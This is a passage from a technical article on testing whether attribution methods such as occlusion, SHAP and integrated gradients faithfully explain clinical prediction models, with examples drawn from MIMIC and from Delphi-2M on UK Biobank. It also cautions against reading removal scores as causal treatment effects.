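An analyst can calculate every removal score correctly and still misjudge what the model relied on. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Researchers have no list of the entries that a trained network relied on for a given patient, so they have to test faithfulness indirectly, and their tests often disagree.

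### Data with known answers

The simplest test uses a task whose solution is a formula. In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add two numbers from a longer sequence. Each time step had two slots; the first held the two relevant numbers, and the second held all the irrelevant ones. A faithful explanation should score each relevant number in proportion to its value and give everything else zero.

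Across 50 trained networks, occlusion with zeros did this almost perfectly, with 99.8% of its total score falling on the two relevant numbers. Arras and colleagues then trained networks to subtract the second number from the first. On this task, only 25% of occlusion's total score fell on the relevant numbers, and the correlation between the second number and its score was −0.69 when it should have been −1. Two other methods passed both tests: the gradient multiplied by the input, and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the prediction backwards through the network, layer by layer.

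Arras and colleagues suggest that occlusion failed because every training sequence contained two relevant numbers, so the network could not properly process a sequence with one missing. Hiding an irrelevant number may also have caused problems, because it left zeros in both slots. This never happened in training, where a zero in the second slot marked a relevant number.

*Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records* (Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues, 2022) used synthetic insurance claims instead of arithmetic. Each patient's history had up to 30 events, drawn from 45 kinds. Ten "adverse" kinds and ten "helper" kinds raised the chance of a bad outcome, ten others lowered it, and 15 were noise. For example, two adverse events and one helper gave a 90% chance of the outcome. In a second data set, recent events had more effect than older ones. If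 N events drove a patient's outcome, the score was the fraction of those events that the explanation ranked in its top N. The average scores for an LSTM were as follows.

| Method | Order irrelevant | Recent events count more |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.993 | 0.805 |
| LRP | 0.993 | 0.818 |
| Self-attention weights | 0.85 | 0.526 |
| Dot-product attention weights | 0.178 | 0.117 |

A low score on such a test may mean that the explanation is unfaithful, or that the model did not learn the rule that generated the data. *TIMING* raises this objection to synthetic tests in general, and Cheong and colleagues' results illustrate it. They also trained boosted decision trees on the second data set and explained them with SHAP at every stage of training. The overlap with the true drivers peaked at 0.764, then fell to 0.723 by the stage with the best AUROC. The explanation method stayed the same, so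 the drop came from changes in the model. If a model relies on noise, a faithful explanation will show this and score lower on the test as a result.

The problem is worse with real data. Cheong and colleagues predicted infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium, from US Medicare claims, and used a list of known risk factors as the correct answer. Of the 30 events ranked highest for their LSTM, 12 were on the list. But almost half of the roughly 1,000 kinds of event in the claims were on the list, so 30 events chosen at random would have done about as well.

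### Deletion curves

For real records, the most common test removes inputs in the order of their scores. The analyst hides the top-ranked item and runs the model, then hides the second as well, and so on, plotting the prediction after each step. If the ranking is good, the curve falls steeply at the start. An insertion test starts with an empty record and adds the top-ranked items. The details vary considerably across the metrics reviewed in *Unifying VXAI* (2025). Researchers may remove a fixed number of features or go step by step, measure the change in the prediction or in accuracy, and summarize the curve by its average or by the area above or below it.

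Removing almost anything can lower a prediction, so a deletion curve needs a comparison. The degradation score compares two curves, one with the most relevant items removed first and one with the least relevant removed first, and averages the gap between them.

| Items removed | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
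| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The degradation score is the average gap, 0.38. A random ranking would score about zero, and a reversed one would score below zero.

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* reports that this score can differ greatly between predicted classes, and suggests that models associate some replacement values with one class. This could easily happen with medical records too. If a model predicts low risk for a nearly empty record, deleting codes from a low-risk patient's record will hardly reduce its confidence in that prediction, however good the ranking is. To correct for this, the paper subtracts a penalty from the overall average score. For two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their average scores. If the explanations of one class score 1 and those of the other score 0, the average is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 and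 the adjusted score is 0. The penalty reveals the imbalance, but not whether the explanations or the test caused it.

A follow-up by the same group, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compared the degradation score with known answers. The researchers hid a pattern, such as a pulse or a raised level, in random noise, and made it twice as strong or twice as long in class 1 as in class 0. The explanations located the pattern better for class 1 in seven of eight data sets, but the degradation score favoured class 0 in six. For individual series, the average correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

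The two measures can disagree without either being wrong, because a network may recognize a raised level from its edge alone. An explanation that marks only the edge could then be faithful while missing most of the "correct" window. Redundancy can also affect how well a method locates the pattern. For one network, when the classes differed in the height of a raised level, occluding one time step at a time located the pattern no better than chance, while integrated gradients scored about 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

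Good average results can also hide poor individual explanations. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) tested a method on 30 sales series drawn at random from 174,685. On average, its rankings beat random ones in both the deletion test (p < 0.001) and the insertion test (p < 0.01), but in the deletion test the margin varied between series by about as much as its average. If the margins were normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to their mean, about one series in six would have a ranking worse than random. If explanations of a medical model varied as much, a doctor looking at one patient's explanation would not know whether its ranking was worse than random.

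Results from one data set may not carry over to another. *NVExplain* (2026) replaced the past values that each method ranked highest with the variable's average and counted how often this changed the forecast enough to count as a pass. TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, passed 99% of the time on electricity-transformer data but 44% on influenza data. It passed more often than integrated gradients on the electricity-transformer and weather data, but less often on the influenza and exchange-rate data. Attention weights did worse than random choice on two of the four data sets.

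### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models, proposed two measures that have since become standard. They put numbers on whether the top-ranked features are necessary and sufficient for the prediction:

comprehensiveness = prediction from the full record − prediction without the top features

sufficiency = prediction from the full record − prediction from the top features alone.

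A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a *low* sufficiency score, since a small drop means that the top features were almost enough.

Suppose a model predicts a risk of death of 0.80 for a patient whose record contains codes for sepsis, metastatic cancer and chemotherapy. Sepsis has the highest importance score in one explanation, and metastatic cancer has the highest in another.

| Top feature | Risk without it | Comprehensiveness | Risk from it alone | Sufficiency |
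|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Metastatic cancer | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The sepsis code scores higher than the cancer code on comprehensiveness, because deleting the cancer code changes the prediction little when the chemotherapy still implies cancer. But the cancer code scores higher on sufficiency, since it produces most of the predicted risk on its own.

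Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. The third, infidelity, tests the sizes of the scores as well as their order. The analyst alters the input, adds up the scores of the altered features to predict the change in the output, and squares the difference between the predicted and actual change. Infidelity is the average of these squares, so lower is better. In the example, the removal scores are 0.20 for sepsis, 0.05 for cancer and, say, 0.02 for chemotherapy. The predicted fall from deleting both cancer and chemotherapy is therefore 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07. The actual fall is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, so the squared error is 0.43² ≈ 0.18.

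According to Shanklin and colleagues, the measures disagree because the general idea of faithfulness doesn't specify which altered inputs to compare, which response counts in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the results. They argue that these choices must depend on the explanation's intended use, and give the example of the notices in which US lenders must state the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. By the same reasoning, comprehensiveness suits a doctor checking a suspected clerical error, while sufficiency suits one who wants a short summary of the evidence.

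### The PyHealth benchmarks

In March 2026, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, published a broad comparison on medical records, using PyHealth, an open-source toolkit. The data came from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and included diagnosis codes, laboratory results and the time intervals between them. There were three tasks:

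- predicting death (137,778 samples)
- predicting length of stay (220,853 samples)
- predicting diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood (179,945 samples).

For each task they trained three models, making nine model-task pairs: StageNet (a recurrent network), a transformer, and StageAttn (StageNet with an added attention layer). SHAP and LIME were so slow that the researchers explained only about 1,000 randomly selected samples per task.

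The study tested six explanation methods against a baseline that highlighted features at random. SHAP and LIME need only black-box access, but the other four need access to the model's internals. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both follow the change in output from a reference input to the real one. GIM corrects gradients for the way parts of a transformer compensate for each other. Chefer's method weights a model's attention maps by their gradients, so it applied only to the six pairs with attention. In each pair, the better method was the one with the higher value of comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency).

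| Method | Beat the random baseline | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random highlighting in three of nine pairs. A method only as good as random highlighting would do at least this well about a quarter of the time, so their results are barely distinguishable from chance. DeepLIFT did worse than random only on models with attention. Chefer's method was the most faithful overall and about 15 times as fast as integrated gradients. It did poorly only on the transformer that predicted length of stay, a badly trained model with an accuracy of 24%, compared with 59% for StageNet.

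Fan and colleagues recommend against black-box explainers for deep clinical models because SHAP and LIME were slow, and were less faithful than the best methods with access to the model's internals. Explaining all 137,778 mortality samples would take an estimated 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. Using fewer altered records would save time but make the explanations less faithful.

The advice is sound for a team that built its own model and wants to explain a whole population. But SHAP takes an estimated eight seconds or so per patient and LIME under two, which is fast enough for a doctor with a question about one patient. Black-box methods are also the only option for a purchased model without accessible gradients, and SHAP beat the random baseline every time.

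The benchmark also left out plain occlusion. Its results for LIME, which used 200 altered records per patient, are weak evidence of occlusion's faithfulness. They also don't establish how much computation occlusion needs, since removing items one at a time from a record of 100 items takes only 101 runs. The win counts omit the size of each win, and the article doesn't specify what replaced the removed features, a choice that can change both measures.

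*PyHealth 2.0* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from a further test by largely the same group. The test covers one transformer, trained with default settings to predict death from MIMIC-IV records. The scores in the last column use the formula from the first benchmark.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer | 0.603 | −0.008 | 0.608 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.029 | 0.584 |
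| GIM | 0.571 | 0.039 | 0.549 |
| LIME | 0.522 | 0.148 | 0.445 |
| SHAP | 0.480 | 0.116 | 0.424 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.323 | 0.157 | 0.272 |

Chefer's negative sufficiency score means that the model was slightly more confident when given only the top features than with the full input. The leading methods are the same as before, but LIME, the weakest in the first benchmark, now beats SHAP on the combined score. SHAP still does better on sufficiency. For anyone choosing between LIME and SHAP, the measure and the model matter at least as much as either method's general reputation.

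### Judging removal by removal

All of these tests remove features and measure how the output changes, which is also how occlusion computes its scores. If a test removes one item and uses the same replacement value as the explanation did, no other method can beat occlusion, because the item with the highest removal score is by definition the one whose removal lowers the prediction most. Infidelity can favor occlusion in the same way. If the test only deletes one item at a time, removal scores predict each change exactly and their infidelity is zero, even for the cancer patient above, where they badly underestimate the effect of deleting two codes together.

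Arras and colleagues dealt with this openly in 2019. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 film-review sentences and measured the change in an LSTM's accuracy. Because occlusion scores each word in much the same way as this test does, they used it as the reference, setting random removal at 0 and occlusion at 100. When they removed the words that most supported the correct answer, LRP scored 97, contextual decomposition (a method designed for LSTMs) scored 92, and the gradient multiplied by the input scored 66. These are good results for LRP, which computes its scores without removing anything, but they don't provide evidence for occlusion, which had failed the subtraction test.

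The same circularity may help explain why occlusion often had slightly better degradation scores in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects*. The circularity is weaker when a test removes many items at once, because single removals don't determine the joint effect. It is also weaker when the test uses a different replacement value from the one used to compute the scores.

Removing many items at once can also make their effects cancel out, a problem *TIMING* identifies. If hiding one reading lowers the predicted risk by 0.10 and hiding the next raises it by 0.10, the prediction is the same before and after, although both readings matter. The paper proposes the cumulative prediction difference (CPD), which hides points one after another and adds up the size of each change in the prediction. In this example, the total is 0.20, or 0.40 under the published formula, which counts the probabilities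 of both outcomes. The table compares the two approaches on a model that predicts death from MIMIC-III data.

| Method | Share of predictions unchanged after hiding the top 10% (lower is better) | CPD for the top 50 points (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, signed | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| ExtremalMask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
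| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

Ranking points by signed instead of absolute values moves integrated gradients to first place on the older measure, because all of the hidden points then push the prediction in the same direction. On CPD, the absolute version scores better than the signed one. *TIMING* acknowledges that CPD has a weakness too, since a method could inflate its score by alternating between points that raise and lower the risk. The researchers who proposed CPD also developed the method that scores highest on it.

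### Retraining and unfamiliar inputs

A deletion curve may be steep only because the altered records are unlike the data the model was trained on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem by setting two conditions for faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of alterations to within a given tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for such alterations. By this standard, a removal test is valid only for a model trained on records with similar gaps. Few purchased models are likely to meet the second condition.

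*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) offers a different remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The analyst removes the top-ranked inputs from every example, trains a new model on what remains and measures its accuracy. Because the new model is trained on incomplete examples, they are no longer outside its training distribution. If accuracy falls, the removed inputs carried information that the rest did not.

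If accuracy stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because the removed inputs may have been useless or redundant. The 2018 paper notes that accuracy might not fall until all of the redundant inputs are gone. For example, if an analyst removes all diabetes codes, a retrained model can learn to rely on insulin prescriptions, even if the original model ignored them. ROAR therefore measures the information in the data more than the behavior of the model that the hospital uses. The pattern of gaps could also reveal the outcome to the retrained model if an explanation method tends to mark different places for patients with different outcomes.

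The procedure also takes a lot of computation. The 2018 paper trained five models for every method and every level of removal, so comparing six methods at five levels would take 150 training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR only on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, because of the computation required. For three methods, including integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. Two methods that produce smooth maps scored slightly better than the researchers' own method, which matched them once the researchers smoothed its maps too. ROAR scores can therefore depend partly on smoothness. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) cites more than a dozen studies that used ROAR to compare methods or to develop new metrics.

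Other researchers keep the original model and try to make the altered inputs realistic. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an extended version of TimeX++, in which a second network rebuilds a complete series around the marked data. A penalty discourages series that differ from the training data. The researchers write that this eliminates the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but a penalty can only reduce it. Training also pushes the second network to preserve the original prediction, so it may put back evidence that the mask had removed, which would make the marked data look more sufficient than they are.

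For forecasting models, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) proposes a stricter standard. An explanation should track the model's output and also identify which variables still affect the forecast once the others are known. A list with one score per reading can't meet this standard because it can't represent links between readings.

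### Agreement between methods

When no other test is practical, researchers often check whether different methods give similar rankings, but two good methods can disagree. In Cheong and colleagues' first data set, SHAP and LRP were equally good at finding each patient's driver events, yet their global rankings differed. LRP put the adverse events first, while SHAP mixed them with the events that lowered the risk.

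Agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness when they share a replacement value or some other assumption. Methods can even agree because they reflect the input more than the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a check for this, in which the network's trained weights are replaced with random numbers and the explanations are computed again. An explanation of what the network learned should change drastically. The maps from guided backpropagation, a gradient method that produces sharp outlines of the objects in a photograph, looked much the same. Occlusion is less prone to this failure because it takes its scores directly from the model's outputs, but an analyst can run the check on any method if the model's weights are available.

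## What the scores say about disease, records and patients

A score can be faithful to the model and still mislead a doctor about the patient. Readers may take a high removal score as evidence for any of three claims:

- the model's output depends on this entry
- the entry predicts the outcome in the data
- changing the condition or treatment behind the entry would change the outcome.

Removing an entry tests only whether the model's output depends on it. To find out whether the entry predicts the outcome, an analyst also needs to know what happened to the patients. Finding out what a treatment would do takes a randomized trial, or an analysis of existing records that accounts for why some patients received it and others did not.

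### Treatments that look dangerous

Doctors on a hypothetical ward give a drug to every severely ill patient and to nobody else. The drug lowers their risk of death from 0.60 to 0.40. The other patients have a risk of 0.10. A model whose inputs include prescriptions but no measure of severity correctly predicts 0.40 for patients on the drug and 0.10 for everyone else.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
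| What happens to the predicted risk if an analyst deletes the prescription? | It falls by 0.30 |
| How do death rates compare in the data? | They are 0.30 higher among patients on the drug |
| What happens to a patient's real risk if a doctor withholds the drug? | It rises by 0.20 |

The model is accurate and the removal score is correct, but a doctor who withheld the drug because of its score would harm the patient. An entry can also predict the outcome without affecting the model. If the record contained a severity code and the model used only that, deleting the prescription would not change the model's prediction, although patients on the drug would still die more often than patients not on it.

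*Learning Latent Space Representations to Predict Patient Outcomes* (Rongali, Rose and colleagues, 2020) presents CLOUT, an LSTM that predicts death from MIMIC-III records. Its risk scores were high for patients prescribed a scopolamine patch. Doctors prescribe the patch to terminally ill patients to reduce secretions in the airways, so the prescription is a sign that the patient is already dying. Removing the patch would only make the patient less comfortable.

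Models of treatment often include markers of severity. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes*, a study of patients taking GLP-1 drugs, warns that its most influential predictors may reflect how severe the disease is or how complex the treatment has become. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* makes a similar point about walking speed in a model of cognitive decline. A high importance score means that walking speed helps sort people by risk, but it doesn't show that walking faster would lower that risk.

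The terms used for explanation methods can encourage readers to mistake scores for causal effects. Researchers often call SHAP with borrowed values "interventional", but the intervention is on the model's input. *Gaining Brain Insights by Tapping into the Black Box* explains that, for brain scans, this approach treats each region as if an analyst could change its size independently of the rest, which is possible conceptually but not physically.

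*Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (2026) presents HealthFormer, a transformer trained on 667 kinds of measurement from more than 15,000 people. It simulates interventions by making predictions from an altered input, so the simulations' value as a guide to treatment depends on how well they match trial results.

### Delphi-2M and one person's cancer risk

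Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) apply SHAP to disease histories in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. Their transformer, Delphi-2M, predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, and of death, from a person's earlier diagnoses, sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a research study of about half a million British volunteers. Each diagnosis appears only once per person, at the age when it was first recorded. The average AUROC was 0.76 for the next diagnosis and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead.

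Many healthy people go years without a diagnosis, so Shmatko and colleagues added "no event" tokens to the histories at random, about one every five years, to let the model update its predictions as people aged. The SHAP software later used the same token to replace different combinations of diagnoses for each of the 100,639 participants outside the training set. It then turned the changes in the logarithm of the predicted rate into one value per token. To mask a person's sex, it substituted the opposite sex.

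Replacing an entry with a "no event" token leaves the dates of all the other entries unchanged, and these tokens appear throughout the model's training data. But if a person received five diagnoses in a year, masking them all produces five "no event" tokens in that year, which would have been very unusual in training. In *From Data to Diagnosis* (2025), published by VVSOR, the Dutch society for statistics and operations research, the statistician Mark van de Wiel objects that these events are fake and make the model's predictions harder to interpret.

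Because the values are on a logarithmic scale, a SHAP value of s multiplies the predicted rate by eˢ. A diagnosis with a value of 1.1 triples the rate, and two such diagnoses raise it ninefold. In one participant, digestive diagnoses with a total SHAP value of about 2.9 raised the predicted rate of pancreatic cancer 19-fold just before doctors found the cancer. If the rate would otherwise have been 0.05% a year, it would rise to 0.95%, so most people with such a history would still not develop the cancer within a year.

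The 19-fold figure measures how strongly the model responded to the digestive diagnoses. It doesn't show that they caused the cancer. The order of events may be misleading, because an undetected tumour can cause digestive symptoms, and doctors investigating them may record several diagnoses before they find it. *Evaluation of trajectory analysis for disease risk assessment*, a review of models that use disease histories, reports that performance fell when researchers excluded the data immediately before diagnosis. It cites a pancreatic cancer study in which the researchers noted that the last codes before a diagnosis may already clearly signal the disease. Shmatko and colleagues acknowledge that next-event predictions often reflect acute illness or diagnoses that doctors refine over weeks or months.

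If the digestive illnesses were early effects of the tumour, treating them would not have prevented it. They could still help doctors decide whom to scan, if their codes appear early enough for a scan to make a difference. An analyst could check this by hiding everything from the year before diagnosis and seeing how much of the 19-fold increase remains.

The pancreatic cancer diagnosis then raised the person's predicted death rate almost ten thousandfold. This is hard to take literally, because if the death rate without the cancer were 0.5% a year, such an increase would imply an average survival of about a week, and many patients with pancreatic cancer live for months. The factor compares the model's predictions for two versions of one record at one moment, and other entries may partly offset it.

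Shmatko and colleagues also averaged the SHAP values over the validation group to show how each disease affects the predicted rate of every other. They always explained the prediction for the last event in a person's record, so the average effect on a disease apparently covers only people who went on to get it. Many effects were roughly symmetrical, so that if disease A raised the predicted rate of disease B, B tended to raise the predicted rate of A by a similar amount. Shmatko and colleagues attribute this to the way the model represents diseases, which places those that occur close together in time near each other. Causal effects are rarely symmetrical, so this is another reason to interpret the scores as associations.

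### The fading effect of septicaemia

Delphi-2M's scores also change with the time since a diagnosis. Cancers raised predicted mortality, and this effect had a half-life of several years. The effect of septicaemia, a life-threatening blood infection, was large at first but dropped sharply, and predicted mortality returned almost to the population average.

Shmatko and colleagues checked this against real deaths. For each person who had had septicaemia, they randomly chose five people of the same age and sex and compared the two groups' death rates over time. The difference faded in much the same way. This comparison does not use the model, so it is good evidence that, in the UK Biobank, a recent septicaemia code predicts death and an old one predicts it much less.

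The decline is weaker evidence that survivors recover, because the frailest patients die first. Suppose 30 of 100 people with septicaemia are frail and have a 90% risk of dying each year, while the other 70 have a 2% risk. About 28% of the group die in the first year. Only three of the frail people survive to the second, so the death rate falls to about 6%, although nobody's own risk has changed. Real patients probably recover to some extent, but neither the SHAP values nor the death rates show how much of the decline is due to recovery.

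Shmatko and colleagues caution against treating the relationships in their model as causes that doctors could use to change a person's future health. They also suggest models like Delphi-2M could support medical decisions, for instance by identifying people to screen. Van de Wiel answers that a doctor choosing a treatment needs an estimate of the treatment's effect, which is much harder to obtain than a prognosis. The positions are compatible for screening, where the doctor mainly needs to know who is at high risk, but not for choosing a drug.

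### Effects of record-keeping

Some of Delphi-2M's associations came from the way the UK Biobank collected its data. The Biobank's diagnoses come from general practitioners, hospitals, cancer and death registries, and the participants' own reports. Not every source was available for every person and period. If a participant's hospital records are missing, all the diagnoses that only hospitals make are missing too.

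Hospitals supply 93% of septicaemia diagnoses, and Delphi-2M predicted the disease at eight times the rate in people who had any other hospital data as in people who had none. For diseases found only in hospital records, the average ratio was about ten. These ratios compare predicted rates between groups of people, so they are not removal scores. But the SHAP values showed a related pattern, in which diagnoses had more influence on others from the same source.

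Missing records can produce such a ratio even if the illnesses are unrelated. In the following invented example, 2,000 people are equally healthy, but only half have hospital records in the database. Each person has a 3% chance of septicaemia, whatever their earlier illnesses.

| Group | People | Recorded septicaemia | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier hospital diagnosis on record | 300 | 9 | 3.0% |
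| Hospital records available, no earlier diagnosis | 700 | 21 | 3.0% |
| No hospital records available | 1,000 | 0 | 0% |

A model that can't tell the last two groups apart will predict a rate of 21/1,700, or 1.2%, for both. An earlier hospital diagnosis, even for a broken wrist, then multiplies the predicted rate of septicaemia by 2.4 because it shows that the database includes this person's hospital records.

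Part of the eightfold difference in Delphi-2M is surely real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker. Shmatko and colleagues say that some of the associations may reflect true clusters of disease, while others appear to be artefacts. Comparing only people with complete hospital records would help to separate the two. The model was also tested on 1.93 million people in Denmark, whose diagnoses came from a nationwide hospital register. Its average AUROC there was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on the UK Biobank. The model's accuracy therefore does not seem to depend mainly on gaps between British sources, although an average over hundreds of diseases could hide larger losses for some.

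The date of recruitment caused another artefact. Most participants joined the study between the ages of 40 and 70, and they had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. Staff recorded smoking, drinking and body mass on the day each person joined, so a model could learn that the risk of death jumps when staff record a person's weight. To prevent this, Shmatko and colleagues randomly moved the dates of these entries to between 20 years earlier and 40 years later. They acknowledge that this probably also weakened the true effects of smoking, drinking and weight in the model, so low scores for these entries don't show that these factors are harmless.

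Explanations by removal are well suited to finding such problems because they test what a model relies on, which can include how records are kept. If deleting a code for a broken wrist lowers the predicted rate of septicaemia, the developers have a reason to investigate, whether or not the two conditions are biologically linked. They might retrain the model with an input that shows which sources are available, or warn hospitals that predictions could shift when record-keeping changes. Similarly, the importance of scan counts in Stanford's palliative-care model raises the question of whether the model has learned from illness or from doctors' activity.

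Shmatko and colleagues could not have identified the cause from the scores alone. They had to know the source of each diagnosis, sort the SHAP values by source and compare the predicted rates for people with and without hospital data. A doctor who sees an explanation that lists only diseases has no reason to suspect that the database contributed to the prediction. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), an atlas of a similar model's internal features, examines both their clinical meaning and their recording context.

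### Do physicians agree with the scores?

Rongali and colleagues tested CLOUT's explanations against medical judgement. They set each recorded diagnosis, drug and abnormal laboratory result to zero in turn and used the fall in the predicted risk of death as its score. Five physicians, who did not know the scores, then rated the clinical relevance of 30 features from 1 to 5. Twelve of the features came from one randomly chosen patient. The average correlations for these 12 were as follows.

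| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Physicians with one another | 0.71 |
| CLOUT with physicians | 0.58 |
| RETAIN, another recurrent network, with physicians | 0.57 |
| Logistic regression with physicians | 0.52 |

The article reports that physicians agreed significantly more with CLOUT than with logistic regression. But the test it cites (P = .04) compares the regression's agreement with the physicians to the physicians' agreement with one another, not to CLOUT's agreement with them. A difference of 0.06 between the two models on 12 features from one patient is also weak evidence. Rongali and colleagues chose those features to cover the top, middle and bottom of CLOUT's ranking. This guaranteed a wide range of scores for CLOUT but not for the regression, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

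The other 18 features came from rankings over the whole population, and for these CLOUT's scores correlated negatively with the physicians' ratings: −0.19 for diagnoses, −0.43 for drugs and −0.37 for laboratory results. Rongali and colleagues explain this by noting that many severe diseases are rare. Weighting by prevalence would rank such diseases low, while the physicians rated how relevant a feature is when a patient has it.

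Agreement with physicians is reassuring, but it has the same weakness as the tests on synthetic data. If a model relied on an artefact of record-keeping, a faithful explanation of its predictions would score badly.

### Reading the number correctly

In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers understand what a score means. They showed 94 members of the public and 69 medical students predictions for invented patients from QCancer, a British tool that estimates a patient's cancer risk. For the occlusion explanations, they replaced one feature at a time with the value of a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex. QCancer predicted a 31.9% risk of stomach or oesophageal cancer for one of the patients, a 65-year-old woman.

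| Feature replaced | Occlusion score, percentage points | Risk after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | 30.8 | 1.1% |
| Age of 65 | 28.7 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | 22.1 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking | 17.7 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | 11.3 | 20.6% |
| Body mass index of 30.6 | −2.2 | 34.1% |

The scores add up to 108 percentage points, more than three times the predicted risk, because the features reinforce one another. The display could also confuse readers by stating that difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%". The risk rose from 1.1% to 31.9%, but a reader could take the statement to mean a rise from 24.4% to 31.9%.

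Each participant saw SHAP charts and either occlusion charts or occlusion text. On a scale from 0 to 10, the public rated their understanding about 0.8 points higher for occlusion text than for SHAP charts, and the students about 0.7 points higher. When both methods appeared as charts, the difference was not statistically significant in either group. This suggests that the format mattered more than the method. But the study had no text version of SHAP, so it can't fully separate the effect of the format from that of the method.

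Most participants could identify the most important feature, but few could say what its score meant. When asked to choose the correct definition from four options, members of the public did no better than chance for either method. Medical students did reliably better than chance only for occlusion, and even then a typical student had about a 39% chance of choosing correctly. A reader who can't tell a change in the predicted risk from a share of that risk is unlikely to tell either from the effect of a treatment.

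### When explanations change a clinician's mind

In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), Brown, Oguss and colleagues measured whether explanations influence clinicians' views. They trained an LSTM on 284,302 hospital admissions to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They then showed 39 nurses and physicians five realistic patients, all with high predicted risks. For each patient, the participants ranked the five features they thought best indicated danger, saw an explanation and could then revise their ranking. They did this for three types of explanation, in random order.

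| Explanation | Average number of changes in ranking |
|---|---|
| Score for each measurement (integrated gradients) | 0.81 |
| Rule that is sufficient for the prediction | 0.68 |
| Changes that would lower the predicted risk | 0.54 |

The average over all three was 0.68. Participants also reported that the explanations increased their trust in the model and understanding of it, and scores for each measurement did best on both. About three quarters preferred a short list of top features to a full one.

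The changes in ranking show that clinicians used information about the model to revise their opinion of the patient. This could help if the model had detected something they had missed, but could do harm if it had relied on an artefact. The study did not test whether the revised rankings were better. An expert had confirmed that all five patients appeared to be at high risk, so participants never saw an explanation of a false alarm. Brown and colleagues warn that, in earlier studies, explanations led to worse decisions when the model's prediction was wrong.

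Studies of whether explanations make clinicians more likely to follow a model's advice have had mixed results. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians estimated the chances of survival of 59 critically ill patients before and after seeing a model's estimate. Adding an explanation did not make the physicians give the model's estimate more weight. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians accepted advice about blood products for surgery more readily when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came with SHAP or with no explanation. Following advice more often helps patients only if the advice is good.

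The best reason to show scores to clinicians is that a doctor can use them to check whether an alert depends on a mistaken diagnosis or an outdated test result, without assuming anything about causes. Interviews with cardiovascular professionals in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* support this use. Most of them considered SHAP excellent for a quick overview, and eight wanted to combine several types of explanation, such as by adding "what-if" scenarios when a prediction seemed uncertain.

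Such scenarios need careful wording because "what if this patient were not on the drug?" sounds like a question about treatment. For the drug at the start of this section, it would be safer to display: "Without this prescription in the record, the model would estimate a risk of 10% instead of 40%. This difference is not the effect of stopping the drug."

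## What the scores reveal about a model's internal reasoning

Removal scores depend only on a model's inputs and outputs. Two models that return the same output for every possible record therefore get the same scores, even if one works out that a patient has diabetes and the other looks the answer up in a table.

### Two programs, one set of scores

Two small programs predict kidney injury from three entries: a diabetes code, an insulin prescription and an ibuprofen prescription.

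- Program 1 checks for the diabetes code or insulin. If it finds either, it marks the patient as diabetic. It then returns a risk of 0.30 for diabetic patients on ibuprofen and 0.10 for everyone else.
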